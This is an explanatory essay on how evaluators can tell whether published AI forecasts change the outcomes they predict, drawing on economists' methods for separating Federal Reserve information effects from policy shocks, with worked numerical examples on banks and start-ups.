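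Economists try to estimate effects on outcomes, not just on market prices, by using the surprise as an *instrument*, which is something that changes a suspected cause, is unrelated to the outcome's other causes, and affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. In 2015, Gertler and Karadi used surprises around Fed announcements this way. Jarociński and Karadi build on that work, using surprises from over 600 Fed announcements and speeches to estimate effects on output and the price level in later months.

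An AI forecaster's surprises usually fail the second condition, because a good forecaster disagrees with the market for good reasons. Suppose the market gives every start-up a 60% chance of success, and a forecaster correctly identifies which have an 80% chance and which have 40%. Surprises of +20 and −20 points will be followed by success rates of 80% and 40%. Each point of surprise appears to add a point to the chance of success, even if the forecaster has no influence.

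Randomly changing the published number solves that problem. In the previous section's example, publishing A's 80% as 85% or 75% at random produced a four-point gap in success rates between the two groups of start-ups. If prices move by a quarter of the surprise, as in the table, the two groups' prices will differ by 2.5 points. The standard instrumental-variables calculation divides 4 by 2.5, which implies that each extra point in the price adds 1.6 points to the chance of success.

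That last step is probably wrong, because it assumes that the forecast affects the funding round only through the market price. Investors can read the forecast and act on it without looking at the prediction market. This violates the third condition and invalidates the estimate of the price's effect, but the four-point gap is still a valid estimate of the forecast's effect, which is what the evaluator wanted to know.

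A long gap between the surprise and the outcome can also distort the estimate. When the Fed unexpectedly signalled higher future rates, forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts, the opposite of what standard models predict. Campbell and colleagues inferred that forecasters learn about the economy from the Fed. Casini and McCloskey explain similar results for GDP forecasts differently. Those forecasts changed over a month, and other news during that month probably affected them far more than a surprise measured over half an hour, so even a modest link between the surprise and that news could reverse the sign of the estimated effect. The same problem arises when a funding round closes three months after a forecast. Randomization removes the bias, but the evaluator still needs the large samples described in the previous section to overcome the noise.

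### What the evidence shows so far

There is little direct evidence that published AI forecasts move prices or decisions. Much of the research tests accuracy but not influence. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), for example, studies language models that predict which words executives will use on calls with investors. People can bet on these words, so an executive could easily read the odds and choose their words accordingly. But the study used historical data and did not examine feedback effects, a limitation noted in the paper.

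AI models can affect prices directly by trading. The *Prediction Arena* (2026) benchmark has models bet real money on live prediction markets and treats market prices as an objective signal for evaluating them. In a thin market, a model's own purchases could move the price it is judged against. An event study of such a model would have to stop it from trading during the study window, or its purchases could be mistaken for a change in other people's beliefs.

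In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) linked 173.7 million prediction-market trades from 2024 and 2025 to 6,990 news articles. They found 44,976 price moves of at least five points that came with heavy one-sided trading. In the days after such a move, journalists cited the market's odds about 33% more often than in comparison periods for the same market. They acknowledge that the same news could have both moved the price and prompted the articles. A market's existing prominence predicted citations much better than the size of the move did.

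They estimate that moving a market by five points and having journalists cite the result would take roughly $0.7–1.0 million of trading. The figure is similar for obscure and prominent markets, because obscure markets are cheaper to move but journalists rarely cite them. They calculate it by dividing the typical cost of a move by the observed rate of citation, so it isn't a price at which anyone could buy coverage.

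Prediction-market odds now reach large audiences. Polymarket has an agreement with Dow Jones that covers *The Wall Street Journal*, and rival markets have agreements with CNN, CNBC and Fox. But Ibrahim and Zaki measured what journalists quoted, not how readers responded. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that market prices are most likely to change behaviour when they are public and easy to understand, price moves last, and people who find the market credible are trying to coordinate under uncertainty. It offers no measurements to support these conditions, but they suggest which forecasts to study first. A widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail could meet all of them, whereas a forecast of Tesla's quarterly deliveries gives hardly anyone a reason to coordinate.

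## Separate what a forecast reveals from the pressure it exerts

A forecast can raise the market price of a bet on a bank's failure in two ways. It may carry *news*, which is information about the bank's condition, or it may exert *pressure*, which changes what people do without giving them any information about that condition. Because both can raise the price of the bet, the evaluator needs a second price that news and pressure move differently. Researchers who study central banks have found several such prices.

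### Reading interest rates and share prices together

On March 20, 2001, the Fed cut its interest rate by half a percentage point, more than markets had expected. A surprise cut normally raises share prices, but the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell sharply within half an hour. The Fed's statement had warned of "substantial risks that demand and production could remain soft", and investors seem to have reacted more to the warning than to the cut.

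Jarociński and Karadi (2020) built a method on cases like this in *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises*. A share is worth its expected future dividends, discounted at a rate that rises with interest rates. A surprise rate rise therefore lowers share prices, both because it weakens the economy, which reduces dividends, and because it makes any given future dividend worth less today. If interest rates and share prices rise together, the announcement must have contained something else. The natural candidate is good news about the economy, which raises expected dividends and gives the Fed a reason to raise rates.

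The "wrong" combination is common. About a third of 240 Fed announcements between 1990 and 2016 moved interest rates and share prices in the same direction. So did 47% of 280 announcements by the European Central Bank (ECB), which fits the ECB's more open style. The ECB has held press conferences since 1999, while the Fed began only in 2011.

The method has four steps.

1. Measure the surprise in interest rates (from three-month federal funds futures) and in the S&P 500 over the half-hour around each announcement.
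2. Assume that only two kinds of shock systematically move both prices in that window. A policy shock moves them in opposite directions, and an information shock moves them in the same direction. The two shocks are uncorrelated.
3. Find the ways of splitting the surprises that obey those signs.
4. Track what output, prices and bond yields do in the months after each kind of shock, using equations that relate each month's values to those of the previous 12 months. The method makes no assumption about the direction of these later movements.

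Economists call the second step a *sign restriction*. In symbols,

interest-rate surprise = a × policy + b × information

share-price surprise = −c × policy + d × information,

where a, b, c and d are all positive. On average, Jarociński and Karadi estimate that a typical policy shock (one standard deviation) raises the futures rate by 0.05 percentage points and lowers share prices by 0.42%. A typical information shock raises the rate by 0.03 points and share prices by 0.28%.

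These are averages because many splits fit the signs and the data equally well, and the paper gives them all equal weight. The split depends on four unknown numbers, but the data provide only three facts about the two surprises, the variance of each and their covariance. The average estimates imply a correlation of about −0.43 between the surprises. With that correlation, the signs alone would allow policy to account for anything from 18% to 100% of the variance in interest-rate surprises.

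A cruder version, which Jarociński and Karadi call "poor man's" sign restrictions, can be done in a spreadsheet. It attributes a month's entire interest-rate surprise to policy if share prices moved the opposite way, and to information if they moved the same way. It therefore assumes that no month contains both kinds of shock. Its policy shocks have a correlation of 88% with those from the full method, but for information shocks the correlation is only 54%. The two methods give very similar estimates of how the economy responds.

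### What the economy did next

The two shocks had opposite effects on output and prices in the United States. These are the approximate responses to a typical shock that raises interest rates.

| | Policy shock | Information shock |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | −0.10% | +0.05% |
| Price level | −0.05% | +0.03% |
| One-year government bond yield | +0.05 points, gone in about a year | +0.10 points, lasting over two years |

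This is good evidence that the "wrong" share-price moves weren't just noise. If they had been, the economy should have behaved much the same after both kinds of shock. When Jarociński and Karadi ignored the information component and treated every interest-rate surprise as policy, the estimated effects on output and prices shrank, because the two shocks partly cancelled each other out.

Share prices can separate the Fed's interest-rate policy from what the Fed reveals about the economy, but Jarociński and Karadi concede that the method can't determine how much of the subsequent growth the Fed correctly predicted and how much its optimism helped to cause. They lean towards prediction, and assume in their main interpretation that people would have learned the same facts later anyway. They also mention the alternative from Morris and Shin, in which a public statement can coordinate people even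 if it contains little information.

### Choosing the second price

Share prices can also mislead. Suppose a central bank reports that rising energy costs will reduce output and push up inflation, and investors expect it to raise interest rates in response. Rates rise and shares fall, so the sign rule classifies the announcement as a policy shock, although the central bank only passed on bad news.

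Andrade and Ferroni (2021), in *Delphic and Odyssean monetary policy shocks*, avoid this by using expected inflation, measured from contracts whose value depends on future inflation. If an announcement raises both expected interest rates and expected inflation, they classify it as Delphic, since the central bank seems to be forecasting a stronger economy or higher prices. If it raises expected interest rates but lowers expected inflation, they classify it as Odyssean, a signal that policy will be tighter than usual under the same economic conditions.

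They applied this to 169 ECB meetings from 2002 to 2016. Before the split, news that future interest rates would be unexpectedly high had the puzzling effect of raising expected inflation while barely moving share prices. After the split, the Delphic part raised share prices and the Odyssean part lowered them, so the two had been offsetting each other.

The method also gave a sensible result in a confusing case. In December 2015 the ECB cut one of its interest rates and extended its bond purchases, but investors had expected it to do more, and Andrade and Ferroni's estimates show a large Odyssean shock toward tighter policy. Using inflation contracts adds noise, because the study had to measure them over two days. For the United States, Jarociński and Karadi added expected inflation to their own method to look for news about supply. Such news accounted for little, and their main results held.

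A broad share index has another weakness. It reflects dividends far into the future, so the lasting effect of higher interest rates can outweigh good news about the next few months. Golez and Matthies, in *Fed Information Effects*, isolated the price of roughly the next six months of dividends. Investors can use options to build a substitute that is worth the same as a share at the end of the period but pays no dividends before then. The share's price minus the substitute's price is the price of those dividends. Over 128 scheduled Fed announcements from 2004 to 2019, surprise rate rises tended to lower the whole market but raise the price of near-term dividends. Someone who looked only at the whole market would have seen the effect of higher rates but missed the good news about the next few months.

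Other forces can produce both patterns. *Common shocks in stocks and bonds* (Cieslak and Pang, 2019) attributes nearly 70% of the average rise in share prices on days of Fed meetings to changes in risk premiums, the extra return that investors demand for holding risky assets. Some of these changes move share prices and bond yields in opposite directions, as a policy shock does, and others move them together, as news about growth does. A method that allows for only two shocks has to attribute each of these changes to one of the two.

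The general approach is still useful for AI forecasts. An evaluator should look for a second quantity that news and pressure affect differently. It helps if the effects have opposite signs, but it is better if pressure can't affect the quantity at all.

### Outcomes that are settled but unpublished

Faust, Swanson and Wright (2004) used quantities of this kind in *Do Federal Reserve Policy Surprises Reveal Superior Information about the Economy?* The American government publishes May consumer prices around mid-June. A surprise from the Fed in early June can't change May prices, so if it helps to predict the May figure, the Fed must have revealed something that private forecasters didn't know.

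Faust and colleagues tested nine statistics, including employment, retail sales and several measures of inflation, on data from 1988 to 2003. They took private forecasts from a weekly financial newsletter. Fed surprises significantly improved the forecasts only for industrial production, which the Fed compiles itself. A surprise cut of a quarter of a percentage point was associated with production about 0.25% below the forecast. This result was no longer statistically significant without a few cuts made between scheduled meetings.

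The newsletter's own revisions were mostly consistent with this. It changed its forecast of consumer prices around only 8 of 58 Fed surprises, and not in any systematic direction. It did revise its retail sales forecasts in line with the surprises, even though the surprises didn't help predict retail sales. Forecasters can evidently react to an announcement as if it contained new information when it doesn't.

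A finding of no news means little if the test couldn't have detected any. Faust and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on ordinary data releases. The newsletter changed its forecast of industrial production after 158 of 213 employment reports, and the changes were generally in the right direction. But for some statistics, especially producer prices, the main test was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect.

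These results are hard to reconcile with those of Jarociński and Karadi. Part of the explanation may be that the Fed can know little extra about last month but still have a better idea of next year. Faust and colleagues also measured surprises only in the current interest rate, which may miss news in the accompanying statement. But they did look for longer-range news, by testing whether the surprises revealed anything about the Fed staff's confidential forecasts up to a year ahead, and found none. Later work hasn't settled the dispute, although in 2025 Jarociński and Karadi still found an information shock after accounting for public news.

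### Two markets on one bank

The test on settled outcomes also applies to AI forecasts. Suppose a bank's financial quarter ended on June 30 and it will report its results on July 25. On July 10, an AI forecaster publishes an 80% chance that the bank will fail by the end of the year. Depositors could still make the bank fail by withdrawing their money, but they can't change how much it lost by June 30. If one market takes bets on whether the bank will fail and another on whether the quarter's losses exceeded $1 billion, the evaluator can compare how the odds in each change after the forecast.

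If the market on the bank's losses moves, traders think the forecast carried news about the bank. If only the market on the bank's failure moves, pressure is the more likely explanation.

When both markets move, the evaluator needs to know how much the failure market usually responds to news about losses. The evaluator can measure this on other days, such as when a large borrower goes bankrupt. Suppose the failure market then moves half a point for each point the losses market moves. The table applies this ratio to four banks. All the figures are invented and show changes in percentage points after a forecast's release.

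| Bank | Losses market | Failure market | Failure change explained by news | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +12 | 0 | +12 |
| 3 | +8 | +12 | +4 | +8 |
| 4 | +8 | −6 | +4 | −10 |

News explains the whole change for bank 1 and none of it for bank 2. Bank 3 shows both effects. At bank 4, traders learned that the losses were probably large but now think failure is less likely, perhaps because they expect the forecast to prompt a government rescue. If so, the forecast is self-defeating, though the failure market alone would have made it look like good news.

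Any error in the ratio carries over to the remainders. If the data fit any ratio from 0.3 to 0.9, news explains between 2.4 and 7.2 of bank 3's 12 points, leaving a remainder of between 4.8 and 9.6. The evaluator should report this range, since a single figure would suggest more precision than the data allow.

The remainder may also reflect something the forecaster noticed that hasn't affected the bank's accounts yet, such as a lawsuit due for judgment in September. That information would move the failure market but not the losses market, just as pressure does. If the forecaster publishes its reasoning, the evaluator can check what it relied on and choose a second quantity to match. For the lawsuit, a market on the verdict would be better than one on last quarter's losses.

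A losses market that doesn't move may have no active traders, so the evaluator should check that it responds to other relevant news, as Faust and colleagues did with employment reports. If the price typically moves by four points in the chosen window, a two-point rise after one forecast could easily be noise. Averaging over 25 similar forecasts about different banks would reduce the noise to about 0.8 points, provided the banks' prices move independently.

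The losses may not be fully settled. A bank's managers have some discretion over how much to set aside for bad loans, and a run in July could affect what they report. A count of loans already 90 days overdue on June 30 would be harder to change.

Traders may also draw conclusions from one market about the other. Someone who sees the failure price jump might assume that an insider knows about large losses, and bet on those too. The losses market would then move even though the forecast contained no news about losses. The banks' published results can help show whether this happened. Suppose that, across 400 forecasts, the average price in the losses market rises from 30% to 38% on release. If about 38% of the banks later report losses above the threshold, the forecasts contained real news. If only 30% do, traders reacted to news that wasn't there, as in the example of the newsletter and retail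 sales.

Suitable markets exist for some subjects. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) finds that the American prediction market Kalshi provides continuously updated forecasts of macroeconomic outcomes. But few individual banks are likely to have a market on their quarterly losses. For a bank without one, the evaluator could show the AI forecast to a random half of a panel of banking analysts, then ask the whole panel to estimate both the losses and the chance of failure. Comparing the two halves' estimates would show whether analysts think the forecast contains new information, but not what depositors will do.

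### Comparing scores on settled and open questions

A released forecast can't influence an outcome that is settled but unpublished, so a good score on such outcomes reflects knowledge, while a good score on open questions may also reflect influence. If a forecaster does much better on open questions than you would expect from its record on settled ones, that is a reason to check whether its forecasts affected the outcomes.

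The comparison has to account for how hard the questions are, because last quarter's revenue is usually easier to estimate than next year's. One way to do this is to have people answer the same questions without seeing the AI's forecasts, and to keep their answers sealed.

In the funding example, forecaster A's 80% forecast raises the true chance of success from 60% to 68%. Suppose A is just as overconfident about a settled question, such as whether each start-up's revenue grew last quarter, and forecasts 80% when the true frequency is 60%. The human forecasters give 60% every time. The expected Brier scores are as follows.

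| | Settled questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.280 | 0.232 |
| Human forecasters | 0.240 | 0.224 |
| A's disadvantage | 0.040 | 0.008 |

A is 0.040 worse than the humans on settled questions but only 0.008 worse on open ones. The change of 0.032 is a sign of influence, but it understates A's true steering term of −0.048. A's forecast made success more likely, which also improved the humans' score from 0.240 to 0.224. The adjustment subtracts that 0.016 as if the open questions had simply been easier.

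A forecaster's mix of skills can also distort the comparison. A system that reads hundreds of web pages in minutes may be excellent at reconstructing last quarter's revenue but ordinary at predicting next year's. Its advantage over humans would then shrink on open questions, which could hide its influence. A forecaster with the opposite strengths could look influential when it isn't. The evaluator can check for this by adding open questions that a forecast is unlikely to affect, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. If A catches up with the humans on those too, influence probably doesn't explain the improvement.

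Benchmarks could make this comparison easier by recording whether each outcome was settled when the forecaster answered. ForecastBench could do this in addition to reporting separate scores for its market and database questions, which Epoch AI notes it already does. The evaluator would still have to make sure that the answer hadn't leaked, since the forecaster could then look it up instead of predicting it.

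### When true news changes the outcome

A forecast can change what happens by revealing true information, so it may have had an effect even when the remainder is zero. At bank 1 in the table, news explains the entire rise in the failure market, but the ratio of half a point per point already includes the withdrawals that bad news normally causes.

How much the forecast changed the outcome depends on what would have happened without it. If the bank's own report on July 25 would have set off the same withdrawals, the forecast only brought the failure forward by two weeks. It would then have had a large effect on whether the bank failed by July 24, but almost none on whether it failed by December. But if the bank had planned to announce new investment with its results, the early news could have destroyed a bank that would otherwise have survived.

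Businesspeople have made the same complaint about the Fed. Golez and Matthies recount that at the Fed's January 2008 meeting, policymaker Richard Fisher passed on a remark by the chief executive of AT&T: "You guys are talking us into a recession." Economists later dated the start of that recession to December 2007, so the Fed's gloom was at least partly accurate. It could still have made the recession worse, but comparing the Fed's words with the later data can't show by how much. With an AI forecaster, randomly withholding some forecasts can show how much they affect events, whether through the news they convey or the pressure they exert.

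## Rule out a shared response to public news

Suppose a bank reports heavy losses on Monday. On Wednesday an AI forecaster publishes an 80% chance that the bank will fail, and by Friday banking analysts have raised their own estimates from 40% to 60%. The analysts may have been responding to the forecast, but they also read Monday's report, which might have raised their estimates to 60% by itself. An evaluator who leaves the report out of the analysis will credit the forecaster with the report's effect. Statisticians call this *omitted variable bias*, and it may explain one of the best-known findings about central banks.

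### Forecasts that moved the wrong way

At the start of each month, the Blue Chip newsletter asks about 50 professional forecasters what they expect of the American economy. Campbell and colleagues compared each month's change in the average forecast with the surprise in that month's Fed announcement. From 1994 to 2007, when an announcement raised the interest rate traders expected a year ahead, forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts by 0.16 to 0.19 percentage points for each point of surprise. (Actual surprises were usually a small fraction of a point.) But a surprise rise in rates should make forecasters expect higher unemployment, because borrowing costs more and people spend less. So Campbell and colleagues concluded that forecasters took the announcement as a sign that the Fed knew something good about the economy.

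*High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, a 2013 working paper by Nakamura and Steinsson (revised 2018), reports the same pattern for economic growth. Across 120 observations from 1995 to 2014, forecasters raised their growth forecasts by about one point for each point of surprise tightening. Tightening surprises also tended to come when the Fed staff's confidential forecasts were more optimistic than the Blue Chip average, and the gap narrowed afterwards.

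Like Campbell and colleagues, Nakamura and Steinsson suggest that the Fed's advantage may lie in interpreting public data. They compare this with the effect of a well-known stock analyst. On August 15, 2007, Kenneth Bruce of Merrill Lynch questioned whether the mortgage lender Countrywide could survive the credit crunch, and Countrywide's shares fell 13% that day. But the crunch was getting worse anyway, so we can't tell from the 13% figure how much of the drop was due to Bruce's report.

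Nakamura and Steinsson's survey results have a similar weakness. The forecasts changed over a whole month, so the comparison works only if the surprise is unrelated to everything else that changed forecasters' minds that month. They acknowledged that this is a stronger assumption than they needed for market prices.

### Bauer and Swanson's objection

Bauer and Swanson (2023) attacked that assumption in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*. They began by replicating the growth result on the 1995–2014 sample, and got a slope of 0.92 with a t-statistic of 2.47. (A t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want at least 2.)

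Nakamura and Steinsson had grouped the announcements into bins, plotted the averages, and seen no sign that outliers were responsible for the slope. Bauer and Swanson plotted every announcement separately and marked the eight that influenced the slope most. Four came when the economy was clearly weakening (March 2001, September 2007, January 2008 and April 2008), and four came when it was strengthening (May 1999, November 1999, June 2003 and January 2004). In the weak months, the Fed had an obvious reason to cut rates and forecasters had an obvious reason to expect less growth, whether or not either paid attention to the other.

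Forecasters answer the Blue Chip survey in the first few days of the month. The government usually publishes its employment report on the first Friday, and figures on inflation and retail sales follow in the second week. The Fed's announcement comes on the 17th, on average. Forecasters have seen all of this news by the next survey. Anyone who then compares the change in their forecasts with the Fed's surprise alone will attribute the effect of the employment report to the Fed.

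But traders also see the employment report. If they have priced it in by the 17th, it should be unrelated to the Fed's surprise, and leaving it out would add noise but no bias. Bauer and Swanson therefore checked whether earlier public news predicted the surprises, and it did. Across 217 observations from 1990 to 2019, news that was mostly public beforehand explained 12–20% of the variation in the surprises, depending on the measure. For example, if share prices had risen 10% over the previous 13 weeks, the Fed tended to surprise traders with rates about 0.015 percentage points higher than expected.

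Their explanation is that traders knew the news but underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond to it. In their model,

surprise = (a − â)x + ε,

where x is the state of the economy, a is how much the Fed changes rates for each unit of x, â is the traders' estimate of a, and ε is the part of the decision that has nothing to do with the economy. If a is larger than â, the Fed's surprises will be positive in good times and negative in bad ones. Traders needn't be foolish to make this mistake for years, since the Fed may have been getting more responsive while they were learning.

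When Bauer and Swanson added the public news to the comparison, the effects changed sign. The table shows the change in the average forecast after a surprise tightening of one percentage point.

| Forecast | Ignoring public news | Accounting for public news |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | +0.33 | −0.59 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.39 | +0.33 |

The right-hand column matches the textbook prediction. The Fed's surprise alone explained 1% of the variation in growth forecasts, while the surprise and the news together explained 42%. In this longer sample, the +0.33 for growth was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, even before they added the news.

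In July and August 2019 they also emailed the chief economists of all 52 firms in the Blue Chip panel, and 36 replied. If the Fed set a higher rate than expected, 18 said they would lower their growth forecast, 13 would leave it alone, five said it would depend on other things, and none said they would raise it. The Fed also publishes its own projections of growth, inflation and unemployment, but 24 of the 34 who answered a question about them said they didn't revise their forecasts in response, and one wrote, "I trust my outlook more than the Fed's."

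Bauer and Swanson acknowledge that people who sell forecasts may not like to admit that they copy. Records of what forecasters did are better evidence than what they say. Macroeconomic Advisers, a firm in the panel, sends its clients a daily estimate of economic growth. It revises the estimate when new data come out, but had never done so in response to a Fed announcement in records going back to 2002.

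If the Fed knew more than the forecasters, its own forecasts should have been more accurate. From 1990 to 2013, the Fed staff's forecasts, which the Fed keeps confidential for about five years, were about as accurate as the Blue Chip average. The typical error for unemployment was 0.42 percentage points for both. For growth, it was 1.64 points for the Fed and 1.60 for Blue Chip. The Fed did significantly better only on inflation in the current quarter.

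Nakamura and Steinsson had anticipated this point, noting that two forecasters who know different things can be equally accurate and still learn from each other. Bauer and Swanson answer that the Fed follows the Blue Chip forecasts closely, so anything extra it knew should have made its own forecasts more accurate than Blue Chip's. That seems right, provided the Fed makes good use of what it reads. But by the same reasoning, the AIA Forecaster probably did have something to tell traders, because it could see the market price and still beat it. An evaluator shouldn't assume that an AI forecaster has nothing to reveal just because the Fed may not.

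Finally, Bauer and Swanson checked share prices. If the announcements behind the growth result had carried especially good news about the economy, shares should have fallen less than usual when those announcements raised rates. Instead, a surprise of one percentage point lowered share prices by about 8% in the ten most influential months, compared with 7% in the others. Shares and interest rates moved the same way only in March 2001, when investors seemed to react to the Fed's gloomy statement. But Bauer and Swanson think the rate cut could explain the fall in shares by itself, because many traders had hoped for three-quarters of a point and got half a point. In their view, expected rates for later months fell because traders thought the Fed would now have to cut further.

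### A surprise in three parts

The two explanations don't exclude each other. Jarociński and Karadi allow for both in their 2025 paper by splitting the surprise into three parts:

surprise = αF(xF − xM) + (αF − αM)xM + ε.

Here xF is the Fed's view of how strong the economy is, and xM is the market's view. αF is how much the Fed raises its rate for each unit of strength, and αM is how much the market thinks the Fed raises it. The Fed sets the rate at αF × xF + ε, while the market expects αM × xM. Subtracting the expected rate from the actual rate and rearranging gives the formula.

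Suppose αF = 1.5, αM = 1, xF = 2, xM = 1.6 and ε = 0.5. The Fed sets a rate of 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. The market expected 1 × 1.6 = 1.6, so the surprise is 3.5 − 1.6 = 1.9.

| Part | Where it comes from | Size in the example | Effect on share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: αF(xF − xM) | The Fed thinks the economy is stronger than the market does | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 | Rise |
| Response: (αF − αM)xM | The Fed responds more strongly than expected to what the market already knows | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | Fall |
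| Policy: ε | The Fed raises rates for reasons unrelated to the economy | 0.5 | Fall |

The market learns about the economy only from the 0.6. The 0.8 comes from good news that was public before the announcement. Bauer and Swanson think others mistook the 0.8 for information.

The division between information and response is partly a convention. One could just as well multiply the difference in views by the market's rate and the difference in rates by the Fed's view, which gives 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for information and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for response. The total is still 1.9. The 0.2 that moves between the two parts exists only because the Fed both sees a stronger economy and responds more strongly to it, so it belongs to neither part alone.

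Nobody observes αF or xM directly, so Jarociński and Karadi use share prices and earlier news to distinguish the three parts. Their earlier sign rule separates information, which raises shares along with interest rates, from response and policy. Response lowers shares because the good news was already in the share price, and traders learn from the announcement only that rates will be higher. To separate response from policy, Jarociński and Karadi use earlier public news, which should predict response but not policy. They also make the estimates more precise by comparing different kinds of Fed events, because the mix of the three parts varies between them.

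They applied this to 686 Fed events from 1988 to 2024. These were 358 announcements from the rate-setting committee and 328 other events, such as speeches and testimony, that had moved interest-rate futures by at least 0.03 points. Seventeen measures of public news explained about 19% of the variation in the committee's surprises, much as Bauer and Swanson had found, but only about 6% for the other events. Even that 6% almost certainly overstates the link, because seventeen irrelevant measures would explain about 5% of the variation in 328 events by chance.

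The information part still accounted for roughly half of the variance in share-price surprises, although that estimate is imprecise, and output and prices rose temporarily after it. The response part mattered in daily data but had little effect on the economy in monthly data. Over the 60 trading days after an event, it lowered share prices and expected inflation, much as an ordinary tightening does. This conflicts with Bauer and Swanson's view that the response part hides the harm done by higher rates.

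Jarociński and Karadi concede that the committee's announcements alone are too few to distinguish between the two explanations. Their argument for the information explanation therefore relies heavily on speeches and testimony, which Bauer and Swanson didn't study.

### Where the dispute stands

In an October conference lecture, *The Past, Present, and Future of the "Fed Information Effect"*, Swanson (2025) narrowed the disagreement. Swanson accepts that something like Jarociński and Karadi's information shock happens occasionally, but sees overwhelming evidence against a large effect that is always present. Swanson suspects the occasional shock is really a change in investors' appetite for risk, which the sign rule can't distinguish from information.

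The lecture also included new evidence from the prediction market Kalshi. On days when the Fed surprised traders with tighter policy, the market's forecasts of inflation, growth and employment fell, which is the textbook response. The data only go back to mid-2021. Swanson is also sceptical of the evidence from near-term dividends, which Golez and Matthies inferred from the prices of other assets. Futures contracts that pay out according to actual dividends don't show the same effect.

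*Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn't Speak* (Miranda-Agrippino and Williams, February 2026) weakens the explanation that old news predicts interest-rate surprises only because traders misjudge how the Fed responds to news. The paper studies the half-hour around the release of inflation and employment figures, when traders change their interest-rate expectations but have learned nothing directly about the Fed's response because it has said nothing. Under that explanation, old news shouldn't predict these surprises, but it did, in much the same way. The researchers found no systematic predictability at randomly chosen times on the same days, which suggests that the pattern wasn't an accident of the data.

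Miranda-Agrippino and Williams conclude that learning about the Fed's behaviour is at best a partial explanation, and they favour an information effect. They admit that new inflation figures might also lead traders to reconsider what the Fed had been doing, though they expect this to matter less. Traders may also underreact to news when it first appears and catch up when the next piece arrives, whoever publishes it. Part of the response to a Fed announcement would then be a delayed reaction to old news, and an AI forecast could trigger the same delayed reaction.

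The effect may also have changed over time. In *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, Rossi, Sekhposyan and Hoesch find that it seems to have been important historically but see no evidence of it in recent years. But Martinez and Sinclair (2025) argue in *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand* that the Fed's published projections are a key source of information and make its surprises larger. This is hard to reconcile with the 24 forecasters who said they didn't respond to those projections, unless traders pay attention to the projections and forecasters don't.

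Economists still disagree about how much the Fed reveals, but both sides now treat the raw surprise as contaminated. An evaluator who compares an AI forecaster's surprises with what people believed or did over the next month could easily repeat the original mistake.

### Why an AI forecast differs from the market price

An AI forecast can differ from the market price for three similar reasons. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance that a start-up will close its funding round, and an AI forecaster publishes 80%.

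- **It has other facts.** It found a large new customer that traders had missed.
- **It reads the same facts differently.** Everyone saw last month's sales figures, but the AI gives them more weight than traders do.
- **It pushes beyond both.** The published number is higher than its facts and its reading of them support.

A forecaster has information if it knows facts that the market doesn't. Interpreting the same facts differently can also be information if the interpretation is better, but it creates the problem that Bauer and Swanson described. A forecaster that responds to public news more strongly than the market will publish high numbers just when everybody else is becoming more optimistic, so its surprises will seem to cause that optimism.

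An evaluator can rerun an AI with different inputs to separate the influences on its forecast, which economists can't do with the Fed. Suppose the AI gives 74% when the evaluator removes the documents about the new customer. The missing facts then account for six of the 20 points. If it gives 70% when it has only the public facts and believes that its forecast will stay sealed, its reading of those facts accounts for ten points, and the remaining four depend on the expected release. The answers vary from run to run, so each figure should be an average over many runs.

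Those four points aren't necessarily a sign of manipulation, since an honest forecaster should allow for the effect of publication. The forecaster may also have ignored or disbelieved the instruction that nobody would see the number. Determining whether it chooses forecasts for their effects requires a separate test.

### Four checks

A lottery over which forecasts to release already controls for public news. The following checks are for evaluators who have no lottery, or who want to know whether a forecast's content, and not just its release, changed what people believed.

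**Controlling for news and prices before the release**
In this invented example, a panel of analysts estimates each start-up's chance of success a week before an AI forecast comes out and again a week after. The figures are averages, in percentage points, for four equal groups of start-ups.

| Public news before release | Forecast minus market price | Change in analysts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Good | +20 | +6 |
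| Good | +10 | +6 |
| Bad | −10 | −6 |
| Bad | −20 | −6 |

Across all four groups, the analysts seem to move by 0.36 points for each point of surprise. But among start-ups with good news, they moved by six points whether the surprise was ten points or 20, and the same holds for bad news. The apparent influence therefore disappears when the evaluator compares only start-ups that had the same kind of news.

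The hard part is knowing which news to include. The Fed doesn't publish a list of everything it read before a meeting, but many AI forecasters record their sources. An evaluator can use those sources and their publication dates as a starting list of the news that everyone was responding to. The evaluator should also include recent changes in the market price, because prices reflect news missing from that list.

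Every control should date from before the release. One of Bauer and Swanson's measures of news was an index that included some data published after the Fed's announcement. If the Fed had revealed what those data would show, the index would have absorbed the effect they were looking for. They repeated the analysis without the index and got the same result. With an AI forecaster, the obvious danger is controlling for a newspaper article that reports the forecast, which would remove part of the forecast's influence from the estimate. Controlling for last week's article about an earlier forecast causes the same problem, even though that article predates the new forecast.

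The evaluator measures how much of the variation in forecast surprises earlier public news explains. A surprise is the difference between a forecast and the market price just before the forecast's release. The evaluator should compare the explained share with the share expected by chance, which is roughly the number of news measures divided by the number of forecasts. For example, 20 measures would explain about 10% of the variation in 200 surprises even if none of them mattered.

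If news does predict the surprise, the forecast may still have influenced people, but a simple comparison can't show it. Bauer and Swanson recommend removing the predictable part of the surprise before using the rest to study slow-moving outcomes. But in Jarociński and Karadi's estimates, the information and response parts still accounted for about 30% of the variance in what remained.

The evaluator should also borrow the comparison in Miranda-Agrippino and Williams's paper and repeat the test on market moves at random times and around announcements unrelated to the AI, such as a company's results. If old news predicts the price move after company results just as well as the move after the AI's forecasts, traders are probably slow to react to news in general, and there is less reason to think the forecasts caused the moves that followed them.

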